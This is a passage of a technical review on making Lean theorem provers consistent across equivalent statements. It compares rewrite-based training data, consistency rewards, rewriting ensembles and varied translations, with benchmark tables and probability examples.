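| Training data | Originals | Variants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 43.3% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| With new problems | 50.4% | 33.1% | 65.6% |
| With new problems and syntax-tree rewrites | 52.2% | 34.0% | 65.2% |

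The new problems account for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the rewrites raised both scores slightly but did not raise the ratio. Tian and colleagues correctly point out that a ratio can fall while the prover improves on both sets, but these results don't show that the rewrites made the prover more consistent. The benefit of the new problems is also hard to interpret, because their proofs came from much stronger provers, including the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and the model may have improved mainly by learning from those stronger provers. Ineq-Comp's variants are also new problems, so these scores don't directly measure success invariance.

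Another weakness is that the procedure drops a rewritten statement from the training data if the two stronger provers fail to prove it, although a new prover may need practice on just that kind of statement. Since the rules are reversible, the program could instead prove the rewritten statement by putting a short conversion in front of a proof of the original.

NanoProof avoids this problem with a less resource-intensive method. Whenever training uses a stored proof, the program may rename the assumptions and shuffle their order, and it updates the names in the tactic to match. The tactic remains correct, so no new proof is needed. However, the method varies only names and order, and its effect is unknown because Kripner and Straka lacked the resources to train a comparison model without it.

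Rewriting problems is riskier when a language model does it. *Harder Is Better* (2026) used machine-written rewrites of ordinary-language questions in reinforcement learning. In samples of 100 from each of three kinds of rewrite, 97% to 99% kept the same answer. The paper argues that the faulty ones do little harm under GRPO because the stored answer no longer fits the question, so every attempt fails and the group produces no update. This argument is reasonable for questions with a definite final answer, which a model is unlikely to hit by accident. It doesn't hold in Lean, where a faulty rewrite may be trivial to prove and would then earn full reward. Lean rewrites used for training therefore need to be made with reversible rules or proved equivalent to the originals.

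### Rewarding agreement between versions

Adding rewritten statements to the data still rewards the prover for each version separately. Consistency training instead trains a model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. In one standard method, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes, the model answers a plain prompt and then trains to give the same response y to altered prompts x. Training minimizes

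−Σ log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over the altered prompts. Researchers have mostly used such methods outside mathematics. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, aims to stop models from echoing a user's mistaken views or giving in to prompts designed to defeat their safety training.

In Lean, a proof copied from one version of a statement often fails on another, so the training target has to include the conversion. For 1 + n = m in the earlier example, the target would be `rw [Nat.add_comm]` followed by `h.symm`, the proof of n + 1 = m. Training on many such targets should also bring a whole-proof prover closer to proof equivariance.

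Agreement by itself is a poor goal, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) treats the model's most common answer to one wording of a question as the correct answer to another wording. The method needs no answer key, but if the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the error.

Penalizing the difference between versions has a less obvious flaw, which *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes for safety training. Suppose a prover solves two versions of a theorem at rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and training minimizes the average failure rate plus twice the variance of the two failure rates. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.82. If only the first rate changes, dropping to 0.6, the total improves to 0.65 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.775 even though the prover has become worse. The paper makes the penalty act only on the less reliable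 version, so that lowering the success rate on the better one brings no benefit.

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, avoid both problems with a bonus for being right twice. Their method, ConsistRoll, trains models on questions about images. It shows the model an image and a rotated copy, divides the usual number of attempts equally between them, and pairs each attempt at one with an attempt at the other. A correct answer earns 1, and both attempts in a pair earn an extra λ if both are correct. With success rates p₀ and p₁ on the two versions, the average reward is

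½(p₀ + p₁) + λ·p₀·p₁.

With λ = 1, rates of 0.9 and 0.1 earn a reward of 0.59 and two rates of 0.5 earn 0.75, so closing the gap now raises the reward. At rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a small improvement on the version with the lower rate raises the reward by 1.4 times the improvement, compared with 0.6 times for the other version. Lowering one rate while the other stays the same never raises the reward.

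Across three models, the method beat plain GRPO by 0.4 to 2.2 points on an average of visual mathematics benchmarks. These results don't show how much of the gain came from the bonus, because plain GRPO trained without the rotated images. GRPO already favors rare successes without a bonus. If no attempt at the weaker version succeeds, no pair can earn the bonus.

Yuan and colleagues call for training that rewards consistency across formulations of a theorem. Lean would be a good place to try this because it can check every proof, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a Lean prover.

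### The rewriting ensemble

Olejniczak and colleagues propose a method that needs no retraining. A rewriting ensemble divides a fixed number of attempts among several versions of a theorem:

1. A program generates K versions of the theorem T and records the tactics that turn T into each one.
2. The prover makes N/K attempts at each version, rounded down, where N is the total budget.
3. If it proves a version, the program puts the recorded tactics in front of the proof, and Lean checks the result against T.

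To generate versions of a theorem, the program searches more than 30,000 Mathlib lemmas that state an unconditional equation or "if and only if", so that every step is reversible. It applies up to two lemmas in a row to each assumption and to the conclusion, and discards results more complicated than the original. It also tries swapping the order of terms and applying Lean's simplification tactics. GPT-5.4 then turns the resulting proof states back into normal-looking theorem statements.

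The program needs a cheap way to guess which versions the prover will find easy. It uses the prover's surprise at the statement:

surprise(T) = −(1/l) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | instructions, earlier tokens),

where l is the number of tokens in the statement. A low value means the text looks familiar to the model. The program keeps the seven least surprising versions along with the original.

If attempts are independent, the ensemble's success rate is

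1 − E[ (1 − s(T₁))ᴺᐟᴷ · … · (1 − s(T_K))ᴺᐟᴷ ],

where E is the average over the versions that the program might choose. Suppose a theorem has two versions, which the prover solves at rates of 0.4 and 0, and the budget is eight attempts.

| Use of the eight attempts | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|
| All on one version, picked at random | ½ × (1 − 0.6⁸) = 49% |
| Four on each version | 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% |
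| All on the better version | 1 − 0.6⁸ = 98% |

Splitting the attempts is a good way to guard against choosing the worse version when you don't know which is better. If the original is better, splitting lowers the result by 11 points.

Splitting attempts between two versions of a prover helps much less on very hard theorems. If the better version has a success rate of 0.004 per attempt, splitting the attempts and picking one version at random both succeed about 1.6% of the time, while using only the better version succeeds 3.2% of the time. At such low rates, the prover needs a way to identify the better version.

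### What the two propositions guarantee

The researchers prove two results about the ensemble. The first is that the success rates of equivalent statements converge to the same value as the number of versions and the number of attempts per version both grow without bound. This requires that any version the program can generate from one statement will eventually be generated from any equivalent statement.

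The proof shows that the shared limit is 1 if the prover has any chance of solving at least one version, because unlimited attempts will eventually succeed, and 0 otherwise. This invariance is weak because a language model normally gives every possible proof some tiny probability, so unlimited attempts at the original statement would reach the same limit. The researchers acknowledge that the ensemble has no advantage over repeated sampling in the limit, and that its value is in how it performs on a limited budget.

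The second result concerns limited budgets. If K and K′ both divide N and K′ is larger, using K′ versions succeeds at least as often on average as using K. This requires all rewrites to be reversible and assumes that the success rates on the different versions are independent draws from one distribution, so the original wording has no built-in advantage. Existing provers violate this assumption because they generally do better on the original wording. The result is therefore a good reason to prefer several rewrites to one, but it doesn't show that rewriting works better than keeping the original wording.

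### When several versions help

The results on the test half of miniF2F-rw are mixed. The last two columns show ensembles of eight versions, which are either the benchmark's rewrites or the original plus seven generated versions.

| Prover | Attempts | Original only | Benchmark rewrites | Original and generated rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64 | 57.8% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 64 | 59.0% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
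| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 64 | 66.8% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, reasoning | 32 | 75.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 32 | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 32 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

Most of these differences amount to a handful of problems. With only eight attempts, Goedel-Prover-DPO lost 3.8 points when it used generated rewrites. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's gain from generated rewrites was 2.0 points on the validation half and 0.8 on the test half. The test result is a better guide because the researchers had used the validation half to refine the method. Nearly half of the validation gain came from having GPT-5.4 write the statements.

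The ensemble helps much more on Ineq-Comp's variants. At 64 attempts, it raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score on them from 37.3% to 45.5%, while the model's score on the original inequalities fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. These results fit the idea that rewriting helps mainly when a theorem is stated awkwardly. Lean's simplification tactics may also complete part of the proof before the model starts.

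With 32 attempts each, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with the ensemble scored 40.8% on the variants, and EvolProver scored 34.0%. But DeepSeek's model already scored 34.8% without rewriting, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The ensemble added 6 points, and EvolProver's enlarged training data added 19. Developers could also combine the two, since the ensemble works with any prover.

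The ensemble adds only about $0.009 per problem for GPT-5.4 and requires no extra proof attempts. Reasoning might still be a better use of the tokens. On the MiniF2F test problems, the ensemble scored 67.6% with 64 short attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which use about 25,000 tokens. With reasoning and no ensemble, the same model scored 71.0% in eight attempts, which use about 30,000 tokens. With about an eighth as many tokens, the ensemble scored higher, at 62.6% compared with 58.0% for reasoning.

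### Varied translations and feedback from Lean

When a problem starts out in ordinary language, a system can vary its translation into Lean instead. *FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a program that builds a collection of Lean statements for each problem. A language model edits and combines earlier statements, using Lean's error messages to repair those that don't compile. A second model judges whether each statement matches the original problem. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then makes 64 proof attempts in total, rotating through the accepted statements.

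The table shows how many problems led to a complete proof of a theorem. The "independent translations" method uses the same models but doesn't build on earlier statements.

| Statements given to the prover | CombiBench (100 problems) | ProofNet (186 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| FormalEvolve | 13 | 45 |
| Independent translations | 9 | 40 |
| Benchmark's own statement only | 18 | 34 |

On ProofNet, attempting varied translations of a problem worked better than attempting the benchmark's statement 64 times. On CombiBench it worked worse, partly because FormalEvolve found an acceptable translation for only 58% of the problems. Without repair, that share fell to 47%.

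Some of the extra proofs are for the wrong theorem. When people checked 161 proved statements from FormalEvolve and two simpler methods, they judged 41 of FormalEvolve's statements faithful and found severe errors in 11. Having several translations makes it more likely that the prover will find one easy to prove, but a translation may be easy because it is wrong. The rewriting ensemble avoids this problem because Lean checks every proof against the original formal statement.

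Revising a rejected proof can also help a prover recover from an inconvenient wording. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes a loop that returns up to ten of Lean's error messages at a time. If a prover offered `h.symm` as a proof of 1 + n = m, Lean would report that the term proves n + 1 = m, which shows that the prover still has to swap 1 and n. Many failures on rewritten theorems may be this easy to repair, but the studies of feedback count solved problems and don't compare equivalent versions of the same theorem.

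### Consistency or more chances

Retraining can change a model's success rate on each version of a theorem, whereas a rewriting ensemble combines the existing rates without changing them. If the prover solves two versions at rates of 0.4 and 0, and the rewriting program always finds both, the system succeeds 87% of the time whichever version the user supplies, so it is consistent even though the model is not. That is enough for someone who only wants a proof, but the model learns nothing, so every new theorem requires the same extra search.

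Real ensembles fall short of this ideal because the generator may produce different versions when it starts from different wordings. On miniF2F-rw, Olejniczak and colleagues started their generator only from the original wording. Starting it from each rewrite would show how consistent the whole system is.

| Remedy | Main cost | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree rewrites as data | 50 candidate proofs per new statement, then retraining | Yes |
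| Renaming and shuffling | Almost nothing beyond ordinary training | Yes |
| Bonus for solving both versions | Half as many training attempts per version | Yes |
| Rewriting ensemble | Fewer attempts at the original wording | No |
| Varied translations | Up to 100 model calls per problem | No |
| Revision after Lean's errors | More text and checking in each round | Only if training includes it |

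A model can also appear more consistent just because it has become more accurate. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. Of the problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one wording, the base model failed to solve 51% in another wording, while the fully trained model failed to solve only 6%. In a DeepSeekMath model, reinforcement learning left this figure almost unchanged, moving it from 54% to 56%.

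Luck could produce a pattern similar to the apparent large gain in consistency in the Qwen result. Suppose a model solves every wording of a problem at a rate of 0.05 per attempt. It is perfectly consistent, but it has only a 56% chance of solving a given wording within 16 attempts, so about 81% of the problems it solves at least once would appear to depend on wording. If the rate rises to 0.3 on every wording, that share drops to 1%.

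*FormInv* (2026) reduces the effect of difficulty by considering only theorems that a model correctly judges true in their original wording. It then counts how many of them have at least one paraphrase that changes the verdict. More accurate models changed their verdicts less often. This measure can also count chance errors as inconsistency if the model gives only one verdict per wording. For provers, the most direct test is to make many attempts at each version and compare single-attempt success rates before and after training.

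A rewriting ensemble could also supply the training data for such an experiment. When a prover fails on the original theorem but solves a rewrite, the ensemble converts the result into a proof of the original. Direct attempts at that theorem would have earned no reward. Training on the converted proofs would resemble the self-training loop in *Position* (2026), in which a model generates outputs, a filter keeps the consistent ones and the model trains on them. If the prover then did better without the ensemble on the original wording of theorems it had not practiced, the prover itself would have become more consistent.
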